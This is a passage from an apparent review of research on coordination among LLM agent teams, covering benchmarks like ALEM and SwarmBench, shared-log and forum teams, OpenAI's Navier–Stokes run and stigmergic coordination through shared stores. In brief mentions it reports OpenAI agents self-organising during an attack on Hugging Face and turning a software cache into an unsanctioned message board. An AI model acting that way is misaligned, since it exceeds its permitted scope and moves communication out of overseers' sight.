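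According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. The shares in the table can't establish this, because they cover only failures and include no comparison with single agents, which can also ignore their instructions or stop too early.

### Skilled alone, weak together

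Better evidence comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026), which scores individual and joint work separately. It introduces a survival game called ALEM, in which teams of three explore, gather materials, make tools, trade and fight. Some actions need two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. Other dependencies are looser, as when one agent collects wood for a pickaxe that another will use much later. The game changes these requirements in every episode so that agents can't memorise them.

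The agents also have to decide who does what. Each has a speciality in which it always succeeds, while the others succeed at it with probability 1 − *α*. On the hard setting *α* is 0.9, so a job that takes the specialist one attempt takes another agent ten on average.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models without training them for the game, each in a team with copies of itself. These are some of the results on the hard setting, as percentages of the maximum reward for ordinary achievements and for coordinated ones:

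| Team | Ordinary | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Reinforcement learners, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 |
| Reinforcement learners, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 was the second-best of the 13 models at ordinary achievements, but this did not make it good at coordinated ones. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, scored half as much as GPT-5.4 on ordinary achievements but more than twice as much on coordinated ones. GPT-5.4's agents helped each other in simple ways and traded more than any other team, but they didn't turn this into joint action.

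Gemini 3.1 Pro matched reinforcement learners that had practised for a billion steps, though the learners were ahead on the easy setting, with 22.0 against 18.0. Earlier agents could therefore coordinate in this game, but only after long training for it, which fits the middle reading of what language models add. The typical LLM agent did much worse than Gemini, with the 13 models averaging 6.2% of the total reward on the hard setting. Three of the paper's authors also played, and they reached 22.1% after only 455 of the 10,000 available steps.

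Tessera and colleagues then took abilities away from two of the models and measured their coordinated achievements again:

| What they changed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7 | 5.5 |

Losing messages did the most harm, though it had little effect on ordinary achievements. Gemini's messages more often assigned an action to a teammate (41%, compared with 31% for Gemma) or settled the timing (36%, compared with 22%). Gemini's notes also helped more than Gemma's, probably because it used them for plans, such as on which step to move and when to hand over wood. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and condition, which it could already see.

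Six teams that mixed different models all scored lower on coordination than the same models did with copies of themselves, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Scores also depended on which model took which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 after all three rotated roles, which made Gemini the miner. These results come from one game, with ten runs for most of these teams, so the exact differences are uncertain.

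### Agents that see only their surroundings

ALEM agents can send messages to the whole team. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents under tighter limits in SwarmBench, which imitates the conditions of ants or flocking birds. Each agent sees only the five-by-five square of cells around it and can send only short, anonymous messages to agents nearby, and no manager directs the group. Thirteen models tried five tasks, including surrounding prey, carrying food to a nest and pushing a heavy obstacle away from an exit.

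No model was best at everything, and only two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, moved an irregularly shaped obstacle. Agents crowded around the food and blocked each other, or formed a cluster that shared nothing with the rest of the group. Some lost track of where the nest was once it was no longer in their last five observations. Sixteen agents pushed a simpler obstacle better than eight did, but larger groups were worse at collecting food because their agents got in each other's way.

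Ruan and colleagues found that messages strongly predicted what an agent did next, often better than what the agent could see did. Yet the content of the messages was only weakly correlated with the group's success, which correlated more strongly with how the agents moved. This differs from the result in ALEM, perhaps because anonymous local messages are a poor way to assign work. The evidence is also weaker than ALEM's, because Ruan and colleagues measured correlations, while Tessera and colleagues tested what happened when they removed the messages. Most of the models are now more than a year old.

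A recent trial suggests that newer models can have the opposite problem of organising too much. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that researchers gave 50 agents, apparently all GPT-6.1 Sol, three hours to build a civilisation. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat. The trial was informal and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

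### How much of the cooperation the scaffold supplies

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that much of the apparent cooperation between LLM agents is scripted. Prompts assign the agents their roles, and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow decides who receives whose output. The agents usually take turns, or work in parallel and wait until all have finished, while real multi-agent systems must handle messages that arrive at any time. Some so-called teams only combine independent answers. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches models to answer a user rather than to work with each other.

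The objection applies to some extent to all the orchestrated systems above. Anthropic's developers decided to have a lead agent and a citation agent, and Kim and colleagues fixed which agents could talk to which. But no programmer chose the subtasks for a particular question, and a fixed task list could not supply them.

ALEM is a harder case for La Malfa and colleagues. Its scaffold gives the agents rules, a message channel and a speciality each, but does not choose the targets or decide when to act. Gemini's team had to settle these by message, and lost most of its coordinated achievements when it couldn't do so. The information in the scaffold still mattered a great deal. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8 to 0.7 when it received the rules of the underlying game but not ALEM's coordination rules and cues. The agents did some of the coordinating themselves, but most did it poorly,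 as La Malfa and colleagues would expect of models trained alone.

### Training models in groups

La Malfa and colleagues want developers to train models to cooperate and compete from the start. Sarkar and colleagues did this on a small scale for the game Among Us. The largest known effort is OpenAI's. The Decoder's *What comes after o1* reported that the company was recruiting a multi-agent research team under Noam Brown, who had worked on Cicero. In June 2025 Brown still compared AI systems to cavemen because they operated in isolation. He thought earlier work on cooperation between agents had relied too much on human guidance.

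According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their work, and they seemed to prefer working by themselves. This gives some support to La Malfa and colleagues' claim that training in isolation left models poorly prepared for teams.

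It also means that their description no longer fits every model. OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams without instructions during the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If group training produced that behaviour, the cooperation came from the model and not from a script in the scaffold. That would be a return to the method of the older reinforcement learners, except that one round of training may serve many tasks.

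It is unclear how much group training adds. When 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on a famous mathematical problem, Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and gave most of it to the model's strength. He did not know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because OpenAI had not run that experiment.

More agents may mainly save time. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, models *N* agents as working *N*^*λ* times as fast as one, where *λ* = 1 means that they never slow each other down. He estimates *λ* at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for human teams. Ten agents would then be about three to five times as fast as one,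 and would use two to three times as much computation for the same job.

Brown's account leaves out most of what an outside researcher would need to check it. He attributed the progress mainly to more general and powerful models, and did not explain what else had changed. The interviews, as Understanding AI reports them, don't describe the training tasks, how OpenAI rewards an agent for its part in a joint result, or how the same model performs with and without group training. They also don't specify whether the agents trained only with copies of themselves. Hanabi agents that trained that way worked very well together but badly with unfamiliar partners, so a model trained in groups could divide work well with its copies and still work poorly with another company's agent.

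## Building on one another's discoveries

Agents can work on the same problem without communicating, and if a computer can check their answers, someone can keep the best one. A team that communicates has to be compared with the same number of agents working independently, because five agents that talk may do better than one just by making five attempts.

A verifier is an automatic check that scores a proposed solution, such as a program that measures how fast a piece of code runs. Researchers write best@*k* for the best result of *k* agents working separately, and team@*k* for the result of *k* agents that communicate. If each separate agent solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does is

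1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each agent has a 10% chance of success, at least one of five agents working independently will succeed 41% of the time. Communication has helped only if agents that communicate succeed more often than the same number working independently (team@*k* > best@*k*), when every agent has the same model and resources.

### A shared log

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with flat teams in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. All the agents in a team used the same model and file system, but each had its own context and drafts folder. They communicated through a log that all of them could read and add to, and they kept shared records of scores, adopted ideas and evidence against ideas.

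At the start, each agent claimed a numbered slot and wrote down its approach. An agent had to pick another approach if a lower-numbered agent had already chosen the same one. Agents were prompted to keep their own approach unless a teammate's was clearly better on a measured result, and to keep at least one difference from the teammate's approach even if they switched. After three attempts without improvement, an agent was supposed to try a different kind of solution. The agents chose all the approaches themselves, but the scaffold included a lot of advice on how to run a research group.

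### Unfamiliar games

Park and colleagues first tested the teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then apply what they learn over six to ten levels. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes any of the 25 public games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra finish them easily, which would have left little room for a team to improve. On each level, an agent could take five times as many actions as the human baseline. The researchers ran 64 single-agent trials per game and 20 trials for each team size.

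Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. For groups of three, the figures were 4.6% and 1.4%. Park and colleagues calculate that it would take 33 separate agents to match a team of five and 13 to match a team of three. All the successes came from four games:

| Game | Best of five separate agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
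| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% |
| AR25 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0% | 0% |

The games LP85 and FT09 account for 87% of the team's advantage, so the average depends heavily on which games the benchmark includes. Teams made some progress even in games they never finished. Across all 25 games, they got further than separate agents in 18 and less far in seven, though never by more than 0.85 of a level.

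LP85 is the basis for the claim that a team can solve a task that no single agent can. The 64 failures don't quite prove this. An agent that solves the game with probability *p* fails 64 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^64, which is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 4.6%.

A single agent could therefore succeed up to about once in 22 attempts and still plausibly produce this record. Five agents working separately would then solve the game in at most 21% of trials, compared with the team's 65%, and matching the team would take about 22 of them. The team's advantage on LP85 is large even under this generous assumption, but one agent may occasionally be able to solve the game.

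Giving one agent the whole team's actions, five times the usual number, didn't help. It cleared each level of LP85 in at most 10% of trials. But when five agents had to split the number of actions one agent usually gets, the team never got past the first level. Each agent needed enough actions to explore the game on its own.

The scaffold may have contributed to the gain by making agents in a team pause whenever they got too far ahead. They could read and write notes until the others caught up, which gave discoveries time to reach teammates who still had actions left. The separate agents had no such pauses because they had no teammates to wait for.

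### What the talking cost

Communication slowed the teams down at first, and the separate agents were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. By the end, a team of five had produced about 24 million tokens, which Park and colleagues describe as nearly twice the total for five separate agents. They also report that matching the team with separate agents would take 4.9 times as many tokens. These figures don't fit together exactly, because the 33 separate agents needed to match the team would use about three and a half times as many if each produced as many tokens as one of the five. The team uses fewer tokens either way. However, the count covers only the tokens that agents wrote, not the computation needed to read one another's messages, which grows quickly with the size of a group.

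### Why passing on progress helps

Suppose a task needs two improvements, one after the other. Agent A would take one hour to find the first and five hours to find the second, while agent B would take four hours to find the first and two to find the second. Working separately, each would take six hours. If they share what they find, A finds the first improvement after one hour and B finds the second two hours later, so they finish in three hours.

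In general, let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time agent *i* needs for improvement *j*. With *k* agents and *m* improvements, the two finishing times are

*T*(separate) = minᵢ ( *X*ᵢ₁ + *X*ᵢ₂ + … + *X*ᵢₘ )

*T*(team) = minᵢ *X*ᵢ₁ + minᵢ *X*ᵢ₂ + … + minᵢ *X*ᵢₘ.

When agents share their progress, the whole team can move on as soon as any member finishes a stage, so a different member can be the quick one each time. Without sharing, a single agent has to be quick at every stage. The advantage of sharing grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages that each take an agent one hour on average, and the time still needed for a stage never depends on the time already spent on it. If five agents work separately for five hours each, the chance that any of them finishes is about 15%. If the same five agents share each completed stage immediately, the chance rises to more than 99.9%.

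Park and colleagues offer this as a simplified model, not a description of real agents. It assumes that sharing an improvement takes no time or resources, and that agents keep searching in different ways afterwards. If ten agents copy one another so closely that they act like two, the team advances only twice as fast as one agent. The model also assumes a verifier that recognises each improvement when it appears. Without one, the whole task is effectively a single stage and the two formulas give the same time.

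### How an idea moves through a team

In one packing problem, agents had to write a program that fits shapes made of up to ten joined squares into as small a rectangle as possible. The score was the share of the rectangle that the shapes filled, averaged over 70 hidden cases. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945 within three hours, while the best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883. A team of LLM agents also held the previous record of 0.894.

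In the winning team, the first agent arranged the shapes in rows and the second put each shape as low as it would go. Both methods stalled at scores near 0.80 because they left enclosed gaps that later shapes couldn't fill. The first agent then proposed putting each shape where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and the score hardly rose for half an hour. The second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every rotation of each shape. This raised the score above 0.90. The third agent raised it further by also counting contact with the walls of the rectangle.

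Other teams considered the same search but couldn't make it run within the time limit. No team in the longer runs matched 0.945, although separate agents improved with more time. Over 72 hours, the better of two teams of four scored 0.922 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.910 with Sonnet 4.6, while the best of 12 separate agents scored 0.893 with Opus and 0.891 with Sonnet. Each model had only two teams, so an exceptional run was less likely.

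Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also worked together for 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy, and got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the smallest human design that Park and colleagues knew of was 2,461. When one team member's version, at 1,993 bytes, had fallen behind the team's best of 1,970, that agent combined it with part of a teammate's design and reached 1,959. Only one team attempted this task, and the human figure comes from an open-source program that Park and colleagues compressed themselves, so both comparisons are tentative.

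Earlier programs could also build on one another's progress. Park and colleagues compare their teams to sequential Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods from the 1990s that score a population of partial solutions and repeatedly replace the weaker ones with copies of the better ones. But a programmer has to define in advance what counts as a partial solution and how to continue from it. The packing agents had no such definition. One described an idea that barely worked, and another understood it well enough to repair it. The middle reading of what language models add seems right for this ability, because programs could already share progress but needed a separate design for each kind of problem.

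### Many small teams

The record packing score was the best of 20 teams, so it depended on repeated attempts as well as communication. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this combination on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips, completing formal proofs and breaking into a browser. They compared 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten, and on four tasks also with one team of 100. Agents in a team could read and post to a shared forum at any time. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, and on most tasks each agent worked for 12 hours.

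A short calculation shows when teams should win. Suppose the scores of one kind of attempt follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The score of attempt *i* can then be written as *X*ᵢ = *μ* + *σZ*ᵢ, where *Z*ᵢ is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since *σ* is positive, the attempt with the largest *Z* also has the largest *X*. The expected best of *N* independent attempts is therefore

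E[ max *X*ᵢ ] = *μ* + *σ* *a*(*N*),

where *a*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal variables. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The second set of 90 attempts thus adds less than one standard deviation to the expected best.

In the task Graph Node Classification, agents write a program that sorts the points of a network into categories. A single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives

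100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7

Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1.

The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. The teams had only 10 chances at a lucky result instead of 100, but their higher average more than made up for it. One team of 100 gets only one attempt, so its expected score is its mean.

If both kinds of attempt vary equally, ten teams beat 100 agents when a team's mean is at least 2.51 − 1.54 = 0.97 standard deviations higher. The formula is less reliable when scores are far from normally distributed. On a task about placing advertisements, some failed runs made the standard deviation so large that the formula predicts a best score of 107 for 100 agents, although the maximum is 100 and the measured best was 77.3. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams would win.

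These are the measured scores for seven of the tasks, where higher is always better:

| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Graph Node Classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graphics-chip code, first task | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
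| Placing advertisements | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Choosing data to label | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Graphics-chip code, second task | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

One team of ten agents beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks, and the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten tasks. With 100 agents, the teams' average gain was 27%, but a 188% gain on the proof task raised this average a great deal, and the median gain was about 13%. Each task had only ten or eleven teams, so the best of ten teams is nearly the same as the best team in the whole experiment, and one exceptional run can change the result.

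Teams helped less when Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams still beat separate agents at every budget on three tasks, though on one of those their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with a hundred. On the proof task, where Qwen's teams had gained the most, separate DeepSeek agents were about one point ahead of teams. Teammates can add little when one agent already does nearly as well as the task allows.

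### Large teams and managers

Wang and colleagues tried very large teams on four tasks, and on all four the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

Copying is one likely reason. In one team of nine agents looking for the source of the pollution, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes of seeing it, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Separate teams can't copy each other, so they keep exploring different solutions. The forum may also have held the largest teams back, because its index showed them only the newest 100 posts and those they hadn't read. Teams of each size above 50 were run at most twice per task. Teams of ten don't always do best, since both teams of 50 reached the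 maximum score of 100 on Graph Node Classification.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work and collected the reports. On three tasks, these orchestrated teams did worse than both flat teams and separate agents. In the pollution search, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. The other agents had to wait for the manager and could not talk to each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the manager or the loss of the forum caused the harm. Managers had helped in Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, which could be divided cleanly.

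Some flat teams organised themselves without a manager. In 86% of the teams looking for pollution, agents began announcing experiments before running them so that teammates wouldn't duplicate them. A single agent gave most of the instructions throughout only five of 707 runs. In one of these, the agent took charge eight minutes after a teammate had found a promising region. It divided up the search, settled a disagreement with a single test and gave teammates steps to carry out in order. It also made one of them wait about fifty minutes. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of its size.

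### Without a score to go by

Agents in all these games and optimisation tasks had some measure of their progress while they worked. Park and colleagues also tested pairs of agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official grader runs only after the agents have finished. A single agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, a team of two solved 60.7%, and the best of two separate agents solved 62.4%. Talking brought no benefit over working separately. The pairs differed by only one or two tasks, and there were only two team trials, so the difference is not evidence that talking did harm.

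On some of these tasks, the tests available to the agents were misleading. For example, when the agents had to set up a mailing list, the test checked whether people could subscribe but not whether they received announcements or could unsubscribe. An agent could pass with a faulty solution and tell its teammate that it worked. The comparison also favoured the separate agents because they handed in two solutions and succeeded if either passed, while the team handed in only one.

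Park and colleagues attribute the poor results of multi-agent debate to the lack of a verifier. In these debates, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Park and colleagues cite studies in which debate often did no better than asking one model to reason step by step, even though it used much more computation. In other studies, agents gave in to a majority that was wrong. Aneesh Pappu and colleagues found that teams compromised between the judgments of experts and non-experts. If an expert correctly estimates 100 and two others estimate 40, a team that averages them answers 60 and does worse than its best member. With a verifier, the agents could test all three estimates and keep the correct one.

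This explanation is plausible, but Park and colleagues did not test it by running the same task with the scores visible and hidden. Two of Wang and colleagues' tasks come close to the hidden-score condition, because agents got the official score only at the end and had to rely on their own tests until then. With 100 agents, teams gained 9% on one task and lost 2% on the other. So teams can still gain without an official score to guide them when agents can build useful tests themselves. Agents in the forums also seem to have deferred to each other less than debaters do. The agent leading at the time received 17.5% of the agreements and the same share of the rejections.

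### Faster or more able

Even when a team does better than separate agents, it may only be reaching sooner what one agent would have reached with more time. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggested that additional agents mostly save time. Park and colleagues cite another Anthropic result that points the same way. Agents that coordinated found more security flaws than separate agents, but they also searched more widely and used more tokens. In the area both groups searched, the cost per flaw was similar.

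Other results suggest that more time is not always enough. The separate packing agents levelled off just below the old record, even with up to 72 hours. On Graph Node Classification, Wang and colleagues found that single agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. A team of two reached 57.4 in six hours, which is the same number of agent-hours as one agent working for twelve. But the better of two separate agents reached 57.6, so the pair gained from having a second attempt rather than from talking. Sharing did help with ten agents, where the team averaged 79.0 and the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1.

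An agent that stopped improving after six hours might still find the answer if it ran for years. These experiments can't rule that out, though it may make little difference to anyone with a deadline. Understanding AI treats it as an open question whether teams gain new abilities or only work faster, since the evidence for new abilities comes from a few tasks.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

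The most ambitious use of a group of agents so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest if a smooth force acts on it.

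OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. They asked some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

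The agents wrote 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or about one message per 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their work between messages. People at OpenAI did some of the coordinating by choosing the problem, assigning the two sides of the question and deciding when groups should share results. The groups began separately, like Wang and colleagues' teams, but OpenAI combined their insights partway through instead of only picking a winner at the end.

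Noam Brown's estimate that the group deserves less than 10% of the credit is an informed opinion, because there was no comparison run with fewer agents. Toby Ord's formula gives an idea of how much time the group could have saved. With his exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, 10,000 agents work between 100 and about 630 times as fast as one. One agent would then have needed one to six years to do what the group did in 88 hours, but would have used only a hundredth to a sixteenth of the computation. This assumes that a single agent could have kept making progress for years. Ord also made his estimate for a different model.

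The proof still needs independent confirmation. OpenAI used its model GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people still have to confirm that the Lean version states the same problem as the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the matter as settled, while Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* is more cautious. In September 2026, the technology site TechSpot reported that mathematicians outside OpenAI would review the proof.

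Credit is also disputed. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that version first and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the question is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

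Few research groups could afford to repeat the run. Axios reported that OpenAI executives put its cost in the millions of dollars. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

### Where science can benefit

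Agents can tell which of their colleagues' discoveries are worth building on in fields where results can be checked or measured. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, a packing program receives a score, and a piece of code runs in a measurable time. Park and colleagues also mention an improved attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK. The main idea for the attack came from an exchange between two of Anthropic's agents. Finding such weaknesses before anyone relies on the scheme helps cryptographers, though the same skill can help an attacker.

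Smaller laboratories could gain too, because a team of cheap agents can sometimes replace expensive ones. Wang and colleagues could run several teams of agents using the smaller Qwen model for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The Qwen teams scored higher than the GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks, including the proof task, where the scores were 52.0 and 47.9.

Much research has no score that agents can try to improve. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors rated the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had judged poorly what would be good enough to publish and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working. The reported results don't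 compare teams with single agents, but a teammate's message would be hardest to evaluate in this kind of research.

The newsletter *Understanding AI* suggests that AI research may suit teams of agents especially well, because it consists of long tasks on which agents can check their progress. Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to speed it up a hundredfold any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions from two papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

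## Coordinating through shared records

The agents in these research teams knew that their teammates would read the shared log or forum. Agents can also coordinate through a record without addressing anyone, and sometimes without knowing that anyone else will read it. This is called stigmergy, which means coordinating through traces left in a shared medium instead of through messages.

### From termites to tuple spaces

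The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest without a plan or a leader. A termite that comes across a small pile of soil adds to it, and the larger pile attracts more termites. Similarly, an ant returning with food leaves a scent chemical called a pheromone on the ground, and other ants tend to follow the strongest trail.

*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarises Francis Heylighen's general account, in which stigmergy requires agents, traces, a medium that preserves the traces, and a rule that links a trace to an agent's next action. The trace may be a mark, such as scent, or the work itself, such as a half-built wall.

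In the 1990s, computer scientists turned the ants' rule into a method for finding short routes, called ant colony optimisation. In a simple version, each simulated ant chooses a path with a probability proportional to the pheromone on it. After every round, the pheromone *τᵢ* on path *i* becomes

(1 − *ρ*) *τᵢ* + *nᵢ* / *Lᵢ*,

where *ρ* is the share that evaporates, *nᵢ* is the number of ants that took the path and *Lᵢ* is its length. Suppose 100 ants have a path of length 1 and a path of length 2, each path starts with 50 units of pheromone, and half evaporates per round. In the first round, about 50 ants take each path. The short path then has 25 + 50 = 75 units and the long one 25 + 25 = 50, so about 60 ants take the short path next. After that it has 97.5 units against 45, and about 68 ants take it. The colony comes to prefer the short path although no ant has compared the two. If something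 blocks the short path, its scent fades and the ants can switch.

Programmers have used shared records in this way since the 1980s. David Gelernter's language Linda gives independent programs a tuple space, a common store of short lists called tuples. One program can add ("late", 417, 40), and another can request any tuple that matches ("late", ?, ?). The request waits until a match appears. The two programs need no information about each other and don't have to run at the same time, but their programmers must have agreed that the second item is an order number and the third a delay in minutes.

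### Traces that a later agent can interpret

LLM agents don't need a separate rule for each kind of trace. The courier's agent can leave its warning about the Mill Road bridge in a shared delivery file, and a bakery's agent that starts work an hour later can act on it, even if the two agents have never exchanged a message. The trace could also be a program for the next agent to run, or a lesson such as "the address search fails for flats, so search by postcode". An agent that reads the lesson gains a skill without training. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes an experiment in which six agents with persistent storage passed on know-how through messages and shared files, while their models' parameters stayed the same.

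*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as places where LLM agents leave traces. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a whole software team that works this way on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some agents look for faults and file a report on each one. Other agents pick up the reports and propose fixes, and reviewing agents decide which fixes to accept. The team includes this review because a group that builds on unchecked work can spread errors.

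A written note also doesn't fade like an ant's pheromone trail. If nobody deletes the warning about the bridge, the bakery's agent may keep booking vans long after the bridge has reopened to lorries. Shared traces don't always work better than private memory. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) cites work by Khushiyant in which they did so only above a certain density, and failed when agents had no way to interpret them.

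### Two halves of one calculation

In most experiments, designers tell the agents that a record is shared. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when nobody tells them. The researchers, at Tampere University in Finland, did the study in response to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents turned a software cache into a message board.

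Each run, or "world", has four agents that use the same language model. Every agent gets a short arithmetic task and access to a store. The prompt describes the store as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace" that saves the agent from recomputing intermediate results, and does not mention other agents. At each step, an agent can list the names of the entries, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. The entries don't show who wrote them.

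In one world with GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report C_A times C_B. Agent 2 had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and report the same product. Neither agent had the other's number, so neither could finish alone. Agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a different sequence and needed no help.

| Step | Agents 0 and 2 | Agents 1 and 3 |
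|---|---|---|
| 0 | List the store and find it empty | List the store and find it empty |
| 1 | Write C_B = 34 and C_A = 39 | Both write "eighth_term", so 77 replaces 52 |
| 2 | List the store again and see three entries | Read "eighth_term" and get 77 |
| 3 | Read each other's value | Submit 52 and 77, both correct |
| 4 | List the store once more | |
| 5 | Both submit 39 × 34 = 1326 | |

Agent 1 had written 52 to the shared record but read back 77. It noted that the stored value was wrong and submitted its own answer.

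Muhammad Waseem rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to Pekka Abrahamsson's original system or results. Both researchers then ran GPT-6 Astra with a shared store and with a private store for each agent. The prompt was the same, so the agents could not tell which kind of store they had. They also ran both versions without the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" in the prompt. Each figure in the table is out of 50 worlds, with Abrahamsson's result first and Waseem's second.

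| Store | Clause about checking again | One or both of the pair wrote to the store | Both submitted the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 and 23 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 |

When the store was private, there were no joint successes, so the agents had been getting the missing number from the shared store. The clause mattered because all the agents checked the store at the start, when it was empty, and partners who wrote to it usually did so one step later. With the clause, 99 of Abrahamsson's 100 paired agents checked again after their partner had written. Without it, none did, and many never wrote their own half.

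### Why some models never coordinated

The nine models in the main study differed greatly. These are Abrahamsson's results for six of them, all with a shared store and the clause:

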